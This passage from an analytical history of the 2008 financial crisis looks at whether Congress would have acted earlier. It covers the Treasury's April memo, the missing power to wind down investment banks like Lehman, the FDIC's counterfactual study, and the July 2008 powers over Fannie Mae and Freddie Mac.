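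A matching fund would probably have added capital at some large banks without preventing the panic, since the effect of October's much larger injection faded quickly. Congress would also have had to vote on it. But it was a more modest proposal than the one Paulson and Bernanke judged hopeless, so there were options in April between $500 billion and nothing.

### What the plan was worth in September

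In *Behind the scenes of the financial crisis* (Ryssdal, 2009), Sorkin called the memo "almost freakishly" similar to the rescue program, then said, "It is TARP." Kashkari, who helped write the memo and later ran TARP, describes it as "No details just concepts". Sorkin is right about the central idea, since the memo's main proposal, a huge public fund to buy mortgage assets, was also what the Treasury asked for in September. But Kashkari is right that the memo left out nearly all the details.

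The plan most likely helped on 18 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suddenly, those bailout buckets looked too small*, Paulson and Bernanke joined a conference call at 8:30 that morning to sketch out a rescue. They put the request to congressional leaders the same day. They probably could not have settled on a mechanism so fast if Treasury staff had not already compared the alternatives. Kashkari says that Treasury wanted as much authority as it could get and that the $700 billion reflected Paulson's political judgment of what Congress would accept, so the sum did not come from a careful update of the memo.

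The Treasury still had to do all the work of turning the idea into a program. The Congressional Research Service's *Auction Basics* describes Paulson's original method as a reverse auction, in which banks compete to sell and the lowest offers win. The Treasury faced more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, each with its own pool of home loans. Its advisers said that even a test auction, for a few hundred million dollars, would probably have to wait until December. Kashkari had guessed that a dozen people could run the program, but six months later it had hired 140. When the Treasury switched to buying shares in October, officials still had to settle the dividend, the voting rights and the size of each investment, which took ten days.

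Fear in the banking system grew during those days. A common measure of it is the gap between the rate at which banks lend to one another for a month and the expected overnight rate, which is normally 0.05 to 0.10 percentage points. According to Kashkari's lecture, the gap was 1.35 points on 18 September, when Paulson went to Congress, and 2.63 points on 3 October, when the bill became law. A week later, while the Treasury was still designing its program, it had reached 3.38 points.

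Choosing an idea took a day, passing the law took 15 days and working out the share purchases took another ten. The April memo could have shortened only the first stage. With a draft bill and a committee chairman ready to introduce it, Congress would have had a text to debate on the first morning, although the House might still have voted it down. The share terms are the clearest missed opportunity, because no law prevented the Treasury from drafting them in May. Some of that work would have been wasted when markets closed, as the matching requirement was, but officials would have been amending a contract instead of writing one.

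The best excuse for leaving the plan so undeveloped is that it had to stay secret. Developing it further would have meant telling auction designers, outside lawyers and a congressional sponsor, and a leak could have done the same harm that Paulson feared from a public request. This argument has some force against approaching a sponsor, but very little against having a few Treasury lawyers work on a contract.

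The memo also did not commit anyone to the better option. Paulson asked Congress for the asset purchases he had preferred in April, although his staff doubted they would be enough. The Treasury could change course in October because the law was worded broadly, as Jester and colleagues had wanted. All four options in the plan were ways of keeping banks open. None gave the government a way to take over a failing investment bank and close it safely, a gap that mattered most for Lehman.

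## The missing power to wind down an investment bank

The FDIC had been closing failed banks since the 1930s, usually without causing panic, but a failed investment bank had to go through bankruptcy. In the summer of 2008, about two months before Lehman failed, Paulson and Bernanke asked Congress to change this. Their request is a better test of their claims about Congress than the April plan, which they never asked Congress to approve.

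### Closing a bank over a weekend

The FDIC normally begins planning 90 to 100 days before a bank closes, according to its study of how it would have handled Lehman (FDIC 2011). Once a bank's capital has fallen to a critical level, its main regulator has up to 90 days to close it. The FDIC uses the time to value the loans, identify those a buyer would refuse, and let healthy banks inspect the books in confidence. Those banks then submit bids, and the FDIC must take the one that costs its insurance fund least, unless officials invoke the systemic risk exception.

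On the day of closure, the FDIC becomes the bank's receiver and takes over the powers of its shareholders, directors and managers. It can move deposits, loans and contracts to a new owner without the consent of a court or the other parties to the contracts. It can also cancel burdensome agreements such as leases. If no sale is ready, it can set up a bridge bank, a temporary institution that runs the business until the FDIC finds a buyer.

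Insured depositors notice very little. Senior managers lose their jobs without severance pay, and shareholders lose their investment. Lenders and uninsured depositors whose claims the buyer does not take on are still entitled to a share of whatever the FDIC earns from the remaining assets, and the FDIC can pay them part of that share immediately.

IndyMac went through a version of this in July 2008. In *Reinforcing Market Stability and Confidence*, a speech at the New York Public Library later that month, Paulson said that the FDIC took over on a Friday, the bank reopened on Monday and no insured depositor lost any money. The FDIC ran the bank until March 2009, then sold it. The buyer took all the deposits and about $20.7 billion of assets, at a discount of $4.7 billion.

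### What bankruptcy does to an investment bank

When a company files under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, the law stops most creditors from collecting their debts, so that nobody can seize assets ahead of the rest. The existing managers normally stay in charge. If the company needs cash to keep running, it has to find a lender and get a judge to approve the loan.

The freeze does not cover qualified financial contracts. These include repos, securities trades and derivatives such as swaps, whose value depends on the price of something else. If one party goes bankrupt, the other can cancel the contract immediately, sell any collateral and settle the net amount. The bankrupt firm cannot keep the contract in force or transfer it to a healthier firm without the other side's consent. The FDIC accepts that this exemption works well in most bankruptcies. But an investment bank depends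 on these contracts, so the freeze does not stop the creditors who are quickest to run.

The imaginary firm from the worked example shows how much this can cost. After its larger loss, it has $3 billion in cash, $92 billion of securities and $97 billion of debts, of which $15 billion is overnight borrowing. Suppose the overnight loans are repos and the firm's failure forces the sale of all its securities at the 25 percent discount used before. The firm then has $72 billion, including its cash. The repo lenders recover their $15 billion, which leaves $57 billion for the other creditors. They are owed $82 billion, so they get about 70 cents on the dollar. If a receiver could prevent the fire sale, they would share $80 billion and get about 98 cents.

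Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy early on 15 September 2008. It had guaranteed many of its subsidiaries' swaps, so its filing counted as a default on them and let their trading partners cancel. Traders usually hold contracts in offsetting pairs, and the cancellations left Lehman's American brokerage with only one half of many pairs, exposed to price changes. The company that settles American securities trades reversed customer transfers it had already made on 19 September. That trapped $468 million of customers' assets, and a court did not restore the transfers until February 2009.

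The damage also spread through short-term debt. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund with $62 billion, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, and within two days of the bankruptcy its investors asked for about $40 billion back. More than two years later, the unsecured creditors of Lehman's parent company had received no cash, while advisers had collected over $1 billion in fees.

### The requests of June and July 2008

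Swagel lists the collapse of a major financial institution among the scenarios that Treasury staff began to study in 2006. The longer-range part of that work became the regulatory blueprint of 31 March 2008, which proposed three main regulators, one for market stability, one for institutions with a federal guarantee, and one for consumers and investors. When Paulson later summarized the blueprint for Congress, he listed a commission on mortgage lending, a federal charter for insurers and several other reforms, but no procedure for a failing investment bank.

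By 19 June 2008, Paulson had told a group called Women in Housing and Finance that the government should "clarify the resolution, or wind down, procedures" for firms that do not take deposits, according to Wrightson's *Henry Paulson*, a collection of his remarks. Investment Executive's *U.S. Treasury head pushes oversight changes* reports that he said in the same speech that reform "will not be done easily or quickly".

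He went further on 2 July at Chatham House, a research institute in London. The Washington Times (2008) quoted him saying that regulators needed "additional emergency authority" and a process that would let the financial system withstand the failure of a large firm. FDIC chair Sheila Bair had also called for an agency with the power to take over and liquidate investment banks.

Bernanke made the request gently in *Financial Regulation and Financial Stability* (2008), a speech he gave on 8 July at an FDIC forum in Arlington, Virginia. Investment Executive quoted him as saying that Congress "may wish to consider whether new tools are needed" for an orderly liquidation. On 9 July, The Washington Times reported that Congress was unlikely to act that year.

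Paulson and Bernanke appeared before the House Financial Services Committee on 10 July. According to the hearing transcript, *Systemic Risk and the Financial Markets* (2008), Paulson proposed flexible emergency powers with a very high trigger, "such as a bankruptcy filing", and said that the work "must begin now and begin in earnest". Bernanke suggested the FDIC's powers over banks as one possible model.

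Barney Frank, the chairman, agreed that the Fed needed more power over risk-taking outside the banks. Then he asked, "How soon?" It was July of an election year and the subject was very complex. He wanted to know whether immediate legislation was necessary, or whether officials could "get by until the end of the year" so that Congress could take up a bill early in 2009. Paulson answered that a wind-down procedure was even more pressing than a new role for the Fed, but that it would take time and they would manage with the powers they had. Bernanke associated himself with that answer. Frank concluded that they would rather do it right than do it very quickly, and Bernanke agreed. (The printed transcript has "and" for "than", almost certainly by mistake.)

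Two members were less comfortable with the delay. Paul Kanjorski, a senior Democrat from Pennsylvania, said that a new Congress could hardly act for another nine months, and that people in the markets were telling him to expect more trouble. He asked whether the Treasury or the Fed needed "extraordinary emergency legislation" in the meantime. Paulson said of the wind-down power that "it would be nice to be able to have that". He then pointed to the Fed's loans to investment banks and to reports that 99 percent of banks were well capitalized. Kanjorski urged him to ask for emergency powers, if he needed them, "before we get to catastrophe".

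Michael Castle, a Republican from Delaware, asked what Congress could usefully do in the short time it had left. Paulson said it should finish the bill on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and start work "immediately and urgently" on the wind-down power, which he did not expect to pass that year. Bernanke did not object to early action but added, "We have plenty of tools."

Paulson returned to the subject at the New York Public Library in the week of 21 July. He gave wind-down powers one general sentence but described a specific, temporary 18-month authority for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The House passed the housing bill on 23 July. At the committee's second hearing on systemic risk the next day, Kanjorski (2008), in *Opening Statement of Congressman Paul E. Kanjorski*, still described finding "an effective regulatory regime" as a goal.

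No Treasury or Fed bill for the wind-down power is known from these weeks. Paulson spoke of ideas and proposals, and Bernanke (2008) wrote in *Regulatory restructuring*, his 10 July testimony to the committee, that the details "require more study". The only draft law that members named in their opening statements came from the Financial Services Roundtable, an industry group. Kanjorski said it would have consolidated regulators, collected data on insurance and extended the Fed's authority over investment banks that borrowed from it.

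### Whether Congress turned the request down

The officials can fairly say that they asked and Congress put them off. Paulson publicly brought up the power four times in about five weeks. Before either witness had named a date, Frank suggested waiting. When Paulson told Castle that nothing was likely that year, he added that "we have heard from you, and we know it to be the case", so members had apparently already told him so.

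But nobody in Congress refused anything, and the transcript makes it hard to blame Congress alone for the delay. Frank asked whether immediate legislation was essential, and neither witness said yes. Kanjorski came close to inviting a request for emergency powers, and Paulson responded with reassurance. Members who took both men at their word had no reason to give up the August recess.

They had good reason to sound calm. IndyMac failed the day after the hearing, and Paulson's fear that warning too openly would start a run applied here too. But that fear was about how the markets would react, and the committee members seemed ready to listen. Spencer Bachus, the committee's senior Republican, said the country had "dodged a bullet" with Bear Stearns and might not be so lucky next time. He wanted a plan for closing large firms that left the losses with shareholders and creditors. This power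 appealed to members who disliked bailouts, in a way that a fund for buying bank shares never could.

Agreement on the aim would not have been enough to produce a finished law by September. Bachus and more than a dozen other Republicans asked in April for a hearing on Bear Stearns and did not get one until July. A full statute had to settle what the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the FDIC would each do, and Congress did not pass one until July 2010. A short temporary power, like the one Paulson requested for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, might have had a chance, but nobody drafted it, so it is unknown how Congress would have voted.

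### Whether the power would have helped Lehman

Even if Congress had passed the power on 19 June, the day of Paulson's first speech on it, the FDIC would have had only 88 days to prepare before Lehman failed. That is slightly less than the FDIC normally takes to prepare to close a bank, and Lehman was a $639 billion group with a large brokerage in London. The FDIC can move faster when a bank runs out of cash, but it had no experience with a firm like Lehman.

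A receiver would also have needed money. Lehman's plan for an orderly wind-down would have taken six months and assumed help from the New York Fed, which told the firm on 14 September that it would not fund a wind-down without a sale to the British bank Barclays. Under the 2010 law, the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury, at first up to 10 percent of the failed firm's assets, or about $64 billion for Lehman. With the legal power alone, the government could have seized Lehman but would have been unable to pay its bills the next day. Including the credit line would have meant asking members of Congress to vote for public money, though as a loan with first claim on the firm's assets.

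The power to wind down an investment bank might have been most useful as a threat. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, decided early in 2008 to sell new shares only at a premium to book value. Late that summer a Korean state bank reportedly suggested paying $6.40 a share when the price was $17.50. Directors would find such an offer harder to turn down if they expected the FDIC to wipe out their shareholders rather than a rescue. Of the 150 institutions that the FDIC prepared to close between 1995 and 2007, only 56 failed.

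### The FDIC's alternative history

In its Lehman study, released on 18 April 2011, the FDIC assumed that the 2010 law had already been in force in early 2008. FDIC staff would have been inside Lehman from March, and regulators could have given the firm until July to sell itself or raise capital. In August the FDIC would have invited bids, offering either to share losses on the doubtful property and private equity assets or to keep them out of the sale. Barclays would have won in early September. When Lehman failed, its operations and the parent's guarantees would have passed to Barclays at once, so trading partners would have had little reason to cancel their contracts.

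The FDIC estimated that general unsecured creditors would have recovered 97 cents on the dollar, while the bankruptcy plan of January 2011 forecast 21.4 cents for senior unsecured creditors. The FDIC's estimate starts with the parent company's assets of about $210 billion. Potential buyers had questioned $50–70 billion of these, and the FDIC assumed a loss of $40 billion. Shareholders and holders of subordinated debt, who are repaid last, would have absorbed the first $35 billion. Holders of the other $175 billion of debt would have lost the remaining $5 billion, or about 3 cents on the dollar. The table repeats the calculation with larger losses.

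| Loss on the doubtful assets, $ billion | Loss left for general creditors, $ billion | Recovery per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (the FDIC's assumption) | 5 | 97 cents |
| 50 | 15 | 91 cents |
| 70 (all of them worthless) | 35 | 80 cents |

The FDIC's estimate depends mainly on the other assets keeping their value and on its assumption that nobody would make a claim on the parent's guarantees. It depends little on how bad the doubtful assets were. A quick sale might have preserved the other assets' value and prevented those claims, but only with a buyer in place. Barclays had identified $52 billion of assets it would not take, and it could not get a British exemption from holding a shareholder vote before the deal. The FDIC believed that better terms would have eased the regulators' worries, which is plausible but impossible to check. It also conceded in a footnote that the American rules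 on cancellation might not have applied to contracts under English law.

The study came from the FDIC, the agency that had just received the power, and the trade press noticed. American Banker's *FDIC Posits Alternate History for Lehman Collapse* compared the exercise to a pastime "usually reserved for Civil War buffs". The Hoover Institution's *Lehman and "Orderly Liquidation"* (2012) offers a more substantial criticism, arguing that the difficulties the FDIC found come from existing bankruptcy law and that a new "Chapter 14" for financial firms would largely remove them. If that is right, the 97-cent figure is evidence against the bankruptcy code of 2008 but does not settle whether a government agency should run the process.

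The Reserve Primary Fund could have survived even a much lower recovery on Lehman's debt than the FDIC's 97 cents on the dollar. That debt was 1.3 percent of the fund's assets, so the fund would have lost about 0.04 percent at 97 cents and about 0.25 percent at 80 cents. Money market funds rounded their share price to the nearest cent, so neither loss alone would have taken it below $1. It is much less certain that the fund's investors would have waited to learn the recovery rate, since they began to run on the day Lehman filed. An orderly end for Lehman also would have put no new capital into any other firm.

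### Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress created the power in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the crisis. For a firm that is mainly a securities dealer, as Lehman was, the Fed and the SEC must first recommend using it; for most other firms, the Fed and the FDIC must. The Treasury secretary must then find that the firm is in default or close to it, that its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm the country's financial stability, and that no private solution is available. If the firm's directors object, a federal court has 24 hours to decide, and if it misses the deadline, the secretary appoints the FDIC to wind down the firm anyway. Paulson had suggested a bankruptcy filing as the trigger, but by that point Lehman's trading partners were already free to cancel their contracts.

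Once in charge, the FDIC replaces the directors and the managers responsible for the failure. It can move the sound business into a bridge company. If it transfers derivatives and repos too, the counterparties may not cancel them because of the insolvency. The shareholders and most unsecured creditors stay behind with the losses. The FDIC repays its Treasury loan from the firm's assets. If they fall short, it recovers extra payments from creditors it had favoured, then charges the financial industry. The act allows no loss to taxpayers. It also requires large firms to write plans for their own closure, known as "living wills", so that the FDIC would have a plan to work from.

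No firm appears to have gone through Title II by late 2026. The large American failures of 2023 were deposit-taking banks, which the FDIC handled under its older powers. No one has yet tried the step that mattered most for Lehman, which is keeping a big trading firm's contracts in place across several countries while its lenders try to withdraw their money.

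## The July 2008 powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In the summer of 2008, no one sent Congress a bill for winding down investment banks, but the Treasury asked for specific powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and got them in 17 days. Paulson announced the request on 13 July, and on 30 July President Bush signed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act (HERA), which let the Treasury put money into the two companies without a dollar limit. The government used the new powers 39 days later, on 7 September, while Lehman was still in business. This episode is the strongest evidence against the claim that Congress would act only after a crash.

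### Two companies with almost no cushion

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought mortgages from banks and other lenders rather than lending to homebuyers themselves. The lenders could then use the cash to make new loans. Swagel describes each company as a combination of two businesses. One packaged mortgages into securities and guaranteed investors against default. The other worked like a hedge fund, borrowing money to hold mortgage securities that earned more than the borrowing cost. It could borrow cheaply because investors assumed the government would back its debt.

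The law provided for much less than that. The Treasury could lend each company up to $2.25 billion, a figure that Paulson traced to 1971, when Freddie Mac had $1 billion of capital. By 2008 the two companies owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. Paulson told senators that the companies were involved in 70 percent of new mortgages and that financial institutions around the world held their securities.

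Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had very little capital compared with the $5.2 trillion of mortgages. The Congressional Budget Office (2008), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, compared four measures of that capital. The percentages below give each measure as a share of the $5.2 trillion.

| Combined capital of the two companies | $ billion | Percent of mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's measure, end of March | More than 80 | 1.5 |
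| Ordinary accounting rules, end of March | 55 | 1.1 |
| Everything at market value, end of March | 7 | 0.1 |
| Stock market value of the shares, 11 July | 11 | 0.2 |

The companies' regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used the first measure and called them adequately capitalized. But that measure included tax credits that had value only if the companies became profitable again. At market value, they had almost no capital left. The riskiest loans made up about 15 percent of their mortgages, or $780 billion, so an unexpected further loss of 1 percent on those loans alone would have wiped out the $7 billion.

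A falling share price hurts shareholders and limits how much new capital a company can raise. If the two companies had tried to sell $10 billion of new shares on 11 July, they would have had to give the buyers almost half of their ownership. Lenders also treated the falling price as a sign that the companies might be insolvent and charged them more, which raised mortgage rates for homebuyers. Swagel writes that a failure "would have meant chaos in financial markets", and that every way of preventing one required Congress to act.

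### The reforms that failed before 2008

Several members of Congress had tried for years to give the companies a stronger regulator. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 15 July, Republican Chuck Hagel recalled that he had introduced such a bill six years earlier and "could not get one cosponsor" from either party (*Recent Developments in U.S. Financial Markets and Regulatory Responses to Them*, 2010). Richard Shelby, a former chairman of the committee, had led its work on another bill. Opponents argued that a strong regulator would weaken the companies' finances. Jim Bunning, a Republican from Kentucky, said that a bill the committee had approved about two years earlier never reached the Senate floor.

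Paulson took up reform when he arrived at the Treasury in 2006. People told him he had no chance because the subject was "a holy war". That fall he and his under secretary, Robert Steel, pushed hard for a law that would let OFHEO limit the companies' activities, but they failed. Some of the opposition came from the White House, where staff thought no deal was better than one that seemed to confirm the government's backing without giving the regulator full powers. Swagel considers this reasonable. No reform became law in 2007 either. Swagel calls that year unconstructive because Democratic leaders and the White House distrusted each other.

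The effort restarted in March 2008, the month of the Bear Stearns rescue. At Paulson's request, Shelby and the committee's Democratic chairman, Christopher Dodd, hosted a meeting with the heads of both companies, who agreed to raise capital. The committee began to move its reform bill. On Friday 11 July, the Senate passed a housing bill that would create the new regulator, by a vote of 63–5 according to ProPublica.

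These failures are the strongest evidence for the officials' view in the companies' history. A stronger regulator would have cost taxpayers almost nothing and might have reduced the danger, but Congress would not create one while the companies looked healthy. By the time Paulson asked for money, however, the Senate had already passed the reform, so he only needed to add his request to a bill that was close to becoming law.

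### The bazooka

Paulson made his announcement on the steps of the Treasury on Sunday 13 July. He wanted a larger line of credit for the companies, the power to buy their shares, and a regulator that could put them into conservatorship. He had ruled out liquidating them because they would then have had to stop buying mortgages when few others were buying.

Paulson also arranged for the Fed to lend to the companies between the request and the vote. Bernanke agreed to this after Paulson had called congressional leaders and told Bernanke that he expected them to agree. At the hearing two days later, Dodd asked why the Fed could not just go on lending. Bernanke said that it had the authority, but that when there was time, the Treasury and Congress should make decisions that might cost taxpayers money.

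Paulson asked the senators for an unlimited sum, arguing that a known limit would give people a reason to test it: "make it small enough, and it will be a self-fulfilling prophecy". He said you may have to take out a squirt gun if that is what you have in your pocket, but "if you have got a bazooka and people know you have got it", you probably won't. A lender who is certain that the Treasury can repay everyone has no reason to pull out before the others, as lenders do in a run, so the Treasury may never have to pay anyone. Paulson said he had "no immediate plans" to use either the credit or the power to buy shares, and that no sudden deterioration at the companies had prompted his request.

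Senators of both parties disliked the terms. Bunning had already called the plan "a blank check" that day, according to the Associated Press' *Paulson sees mortgage assistance as backup* (2008). He told Paulson that whenever Congress provided money of this kind, "it always gets used". Shelby asked what would trigger a purchase, and why the committee was meeting at all if the companies were as sound as their regulator said. Hagel asked whether the companies' managers should be held accountable. Paulson replied that the government could look at terms if public money went in, and Hagel said that would be too late.

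Jon Tester, a Democrat from Montana, said the Treasury could end up spending $1 trillion and asked several times what would happen if Congress did nothing. Paulson said the companies were essential to the housing market but would not speculate further. So he was asking for an unlimited sum without describing the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. He later said he could not have done this for the banks. He could be vague in July because the senators could follow the share prices themselves, and Bunning read them out during the hearing. Dimsdale (2008) reported for Marketplace that Fannie Mae's shares fell 27 percent that day and Freddie Mac's fell 26 percent.

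Paulson replied to Bunning that the companies' borrowing costs were holding steady and that nobody could stabilize a share price. He was right to separate the two. Shareholders were selling because of his plan, but the companies could still borrow throughout August, so the request did not set off the kind of run he feared a request for the banks would start. That is only partly reassuring, because the lenders had the Fed's promise to rely on and good reason to expect Congress to agree.

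### What Congress expected it to cost

On 22 July, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the new authority would cost $25 billion. It ran thousands of possible paths for house prices through a model of the companies' mortgages and calculated how much money the companies would need in each case. It found a better than even chance that the Treasury would never use the authority, and an almost 5 percent chance that further losses would exceed $100 billion.

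The $25 billion was therefore an average that included many cases with no cost. If the chance that the powers would go unused was exactly half, the average cost in the remaining cases would be $50 billion. The chance was higher than half, so that average would be higher too. The budget office explained that taxpayers would pay if house prices kept falling but would gain nothing directly if prices recovered.

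The office also warned that investors already seemed to assume Congress would grant the request, so refusing it could cause turmoil in financial and housing markets. Paulson cites the same danger to explain why he did not ask for bank money earlier. In July this danger helped him, because once he had asked in public, members had to weigh the damage a no vote could do.

### The bargain and the votes

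Democrats wanted help for homeowners. Dodd found it ironic that the administration was asking for this much money after critics had spent a year calling his ideas to prevent foreclosures "costly bailouts". The final bill let the Federal Housing Administration insure up to $300 billion of new mortgages for struggling borrowers if their lenders reduced the debt to 90 percent of the home's current value. It also included a tax credit for some first-time buyers and $3.92 billion in grants to states and cities for foreclosed properties. Bunning complained that a housing fund would take $500–800 million a year from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while Paulson was trying to support them. Paulson said the fund was not his idea, but he wanted the bill passed.

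*House Passes American Housing Rescue & Foreclosure Prevention Act* (2008), from the office of Democratic House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, opened with the help for families facing foreclosure and then turned to the new regulator. Members who were uneasy about unlimited support for two large companies could tell voters they had voted for housing relief.

| Vote | Yes | No | Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no |
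|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 23 July | 272 | 152 | 227–3 | 45–149 |
| Senate, 26 July | 72 | 13 | 43–0 | 27–13 |

The party figures come from ProPublica's *House Vote 519* and *Senate Vote 186*. Two independents also voted yes in the Senate. The day before its final vote, the Senate voted 80 to 13 to end debate, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 110th Congress* (2008).

The House roll call in the Congressional Record (2008) shows that the two senior House Republicans, John Boehner and Roy Blunt, voted no. So did Spencer Bachus, who two weeks earlier had asked for a plan to close large firms without a bailout. The Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, voted yes, along with Shelby and Hagel. Of the Democrats who had pressed Paulson about the unlimited sum, Dodd, Tester and Robert Menendez voted yes, and Thomas Carper was absent but would have voted yes, according to the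 Congressional Record (2008) for 26 July. Bunning was also absent and would have voted no. Economists have since tested statistically what influenced members' votes in July, but the party split is clear from the totals.

The July vote is also hard to reconcile with Swagel's view that Democrats would have supported a bank rescue only if enough Republicans shared the blame. Fewer than one in four House Republicans who voted supported the bill, and Democrats alone provided a majority. The bill contained much of what Democrats had been asking for.

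### What HERA allowed

HERA combined temporary money with permanent changes in supervision. Its main provisions on the two companies were these:

- **Purchases.** The Treasury could buy any of the companies' debt, mortgage securities or shares, "in any amounts", according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3221 Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008* (2008). The Congressional Research Service's *Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008* adds that the secretary could set whatever terms he thought appropriate. The power also covered the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to mortgage lenders.
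- **Expiry.** The authority to buy lapsed on 31 December 2009. Paulson had chosen about 18 months so that the next president would not face an immediate deadline.
- **Debt limit.** The law raised the legal limit on federal borrowing to $10.6 trillion, according to a bill summary quoted by The New American, a conservative magazine. Swagel treats the debt limit as the only ceiling on the purchases.
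- **Regulator.** A new Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) replaced OFHEO and the board that oversaw the Federal Home Loan Banks.
- **Conservatorship.** The FHFA could take control of either company without consulting Congress. Swagel says that under the earlier law, this step would have required congressional approval and the companies might have defeated it in court.

Swagel writes that nobody expected to use the last power so soon. It turned out to matter as much as the money. A week after using it, the Treasury's lawyers had no comparable procedure for Lehman.

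### From backstop to takeover

By Monday 28 July, two days before the signing, Paulson had begun to doubt his promise. He told his staff that day to find out whether the companies were solvent, and the Treasury engaged the investment bank Morgan Stanley to examine their books. Several weeks later, Morgan Stanley's team reported that both were deeply insolvent and that Freddie Mac was in worse shape. Treasury staff were amazed that the companies seemed to have made accounting choices that hid their problems, even though both had been through accounting scandals a few years earlier.

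Investors remained worried. In early June, Fannie Mae paid about 0.65 percentage points more than the Treasury to borrow for five years. By 5 September, the gap had widened to 0.94 points, and the share prices of both companies were still falling. Swagel's explanation is that investors mostly believed that the government stood behind the debt but doubted that the companies were solvent.

The bazooka argument fits an illiquid firm, because lenders who expect repayment can keep lending. When a firm is insolvent, somebody must cover the shortfall, and the July law did not say when the Treasury would do so or how much existing shareholders would lose. Potential buyers of new shares had to consider that the government might take over on its own terms soon afterward. Lenders had a similar but smaller worry, because a five-year bond sold in September 2008 would fall due almost four years after the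 Treasury's authority expired. That authority was unlimited in amount, but the law did not require the Treasury to use it, and investors wanted a commitment.

Exercising the power also took weeks. FHFA examiners had supervised the companies for years and struggled to accept that they had gone so wrong, and the agency's head, James Lockhart, could not easily overrule them. The Treasury wanted a case that would hold up if the companies sued. Fannie Mae was more likely to fight because it seemed to be in better condition. Paulson was ready to threaten to say publicly that he could not in good conscience invest taxpayers' money in the companies, which would have destroyed them. He did not need to make the threat. After meetings with Paulson, Bernanke and Lockhart, both companies gave in, and the government announced the conservatorships on Sunday 7 September.

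The Treasury committed up to $100 billion to each company under agreements known as "keepwells", promising enough new capital to keep the company's net worth from falling below zero. It also set up a lending facility and a program to buy the companies' mortgage securities. In return it received 79.9 percent of the ownership and preferred stock on terms that nearly wiped out the existing shareholders. At 80 percent, accounting rules would have put the companies' assets and liabilities on the government's books.

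The $200 billion total was eight times the budget office's expected cost, though the total was a ceiling and the expected cost was an average. Even the ceiling was a guess. Swagel admits that the Treasury never properly discussed the figure of $100 billion for each company, and the Obama administration later raised it. After September, the companies still paid more than the Treasury to borrow. Only Congress could make their debt a full obligation of the United States, and some investors did not understand at first that the keepwells were the guarantee. In late November, the Fed announced that it would buy the companies' debt and mortgage securities itself.

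### How much the July law proves

The July law refutes Bernanke's version of the claim, that a large firm had to fail first. Congress gave the Treasury open-ended power over two of the largest financial companies in the world while both were still operating and borrowing. It did so in an election year, over the objections of most House Republicans, and almost as fast as it later passed EESA. The power was also meant to be the kind of unused standby fund that Swagel had called "doubly unimaginable", and the budget office thought it would probably stay unused.

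This episode does much less damage to Swagel's version, because by 13 July anyone could see that a crisis was imminent. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had lost most of their market value, and IndyMac had failed two days earlier. The same Congress that had left the regulator bill unfinished through 2007 passed it, with unlimited money attached, after the share prices plunged. Congress probably needed to see distress before it would act, though not an outright collapse. The officials' defence still has a gap, because the run on Bear Stearns, an investment bank, had been plainly visible in March, and they asked for nothing comparable for banks in the following months.

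Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were arguably a special case. Congress had created the companies and already given them a line of credit, and they had supporters in both parties. At the hearing, Dodd insisted that they were never "bottom feeders" and blamed predatory lenders for the crisis. Paulson could describe his request as updating a figure from 1971. He could also tell senators that it would benefit every American who wanted to buy a home or refinance a mortgage, an argument that would have been much harder to make for Citigroup or Lehman.

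Paulson's argument for the July power also would not have carried over easily to bank capital. He could describe that power as a backstop that might never be used, because the companies' regulator called them healthy. Bank capital only works if the Treasury spends it, so a request in May would have required members of Congress to accept a real cost. A standby fund, available only if private investors withdrew, would have been closer to the July model. Nobody proposed one, so the comparison cannot show that it would have passed.

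The bargain behind the July rescue, however, is relevant to the banks. In April, Kashkari and Swagel listed the political pressure to help homeowners as a drawback of their plan for the banks. In July, that pressure produced 227 Democratic votes for a rescue that many of those members distrusted. In return, the administration accepted foreclosure relief and a housing fund that it had not wanted. If the Treasury had been willing to make similar concessions in the spring, it might at least have found a sponsor.

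The July success later damaged Paulson's credibility. He had told senators that the companies should remain "shareholder-owned" and that he did not expect to use the power, but 54 days later the government controlled both. Swagel insists that Paulson did not set the companies up to fail, and the order of events supports him, since the Morgan Stanley review came after the hearing. But Bunning's prediction had come true, and journalists repeated the word "bazooka" for months. Any member who had trusted Paulson's assurance in July had a reason to discount the next one. It is impossible to say how many votes he lost in September as a result, because most House Republicans had already opposed him.

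On 17 September, before he asked for the $700 billion, Paulson told his staff that any new action had to be "decisive and overwhelming", because the July announcement had left the companies' position unresolved. He also refused to look for a way to rescue the banks under the July law, such as reinterpreting it to use the $300 billion meant for homeowners' mortgages, because he wanted Congress to endorse a bank rescue explicitly.

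## Whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully have saved Lehman Brothers

Paulson would not stretch the July housing law to rescue banks, but Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act already let the Fed lend to firms that were not banks. The Fed used it for Bear Stearns in March 2008 and for the insurer AIG on 16 September. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September without such a loan. Bernanke, Geithner and the Fed's lawyers say that the clause did not permit a loan to Lehman. If they are right, only Congress could have authorized one. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, studied the records at length and concluded in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016) that the Fed had the power to lend and chose not to use it.

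### What the clause required in 2008

Congress added Section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932. In 2008, it let the Fed lend to any "individual, partnership, or corporation" on three conditions. At least five members of the Fed's Board of Governors had to authorize the loan and find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent". The regional Reserve Bank making the loan had to obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks. And the loan had to be "indorsed or otherwise secured to the satisfaction of the Reserve Bank". An indorsement is someone else's promise to repay, and the other usual form of security is collateral.

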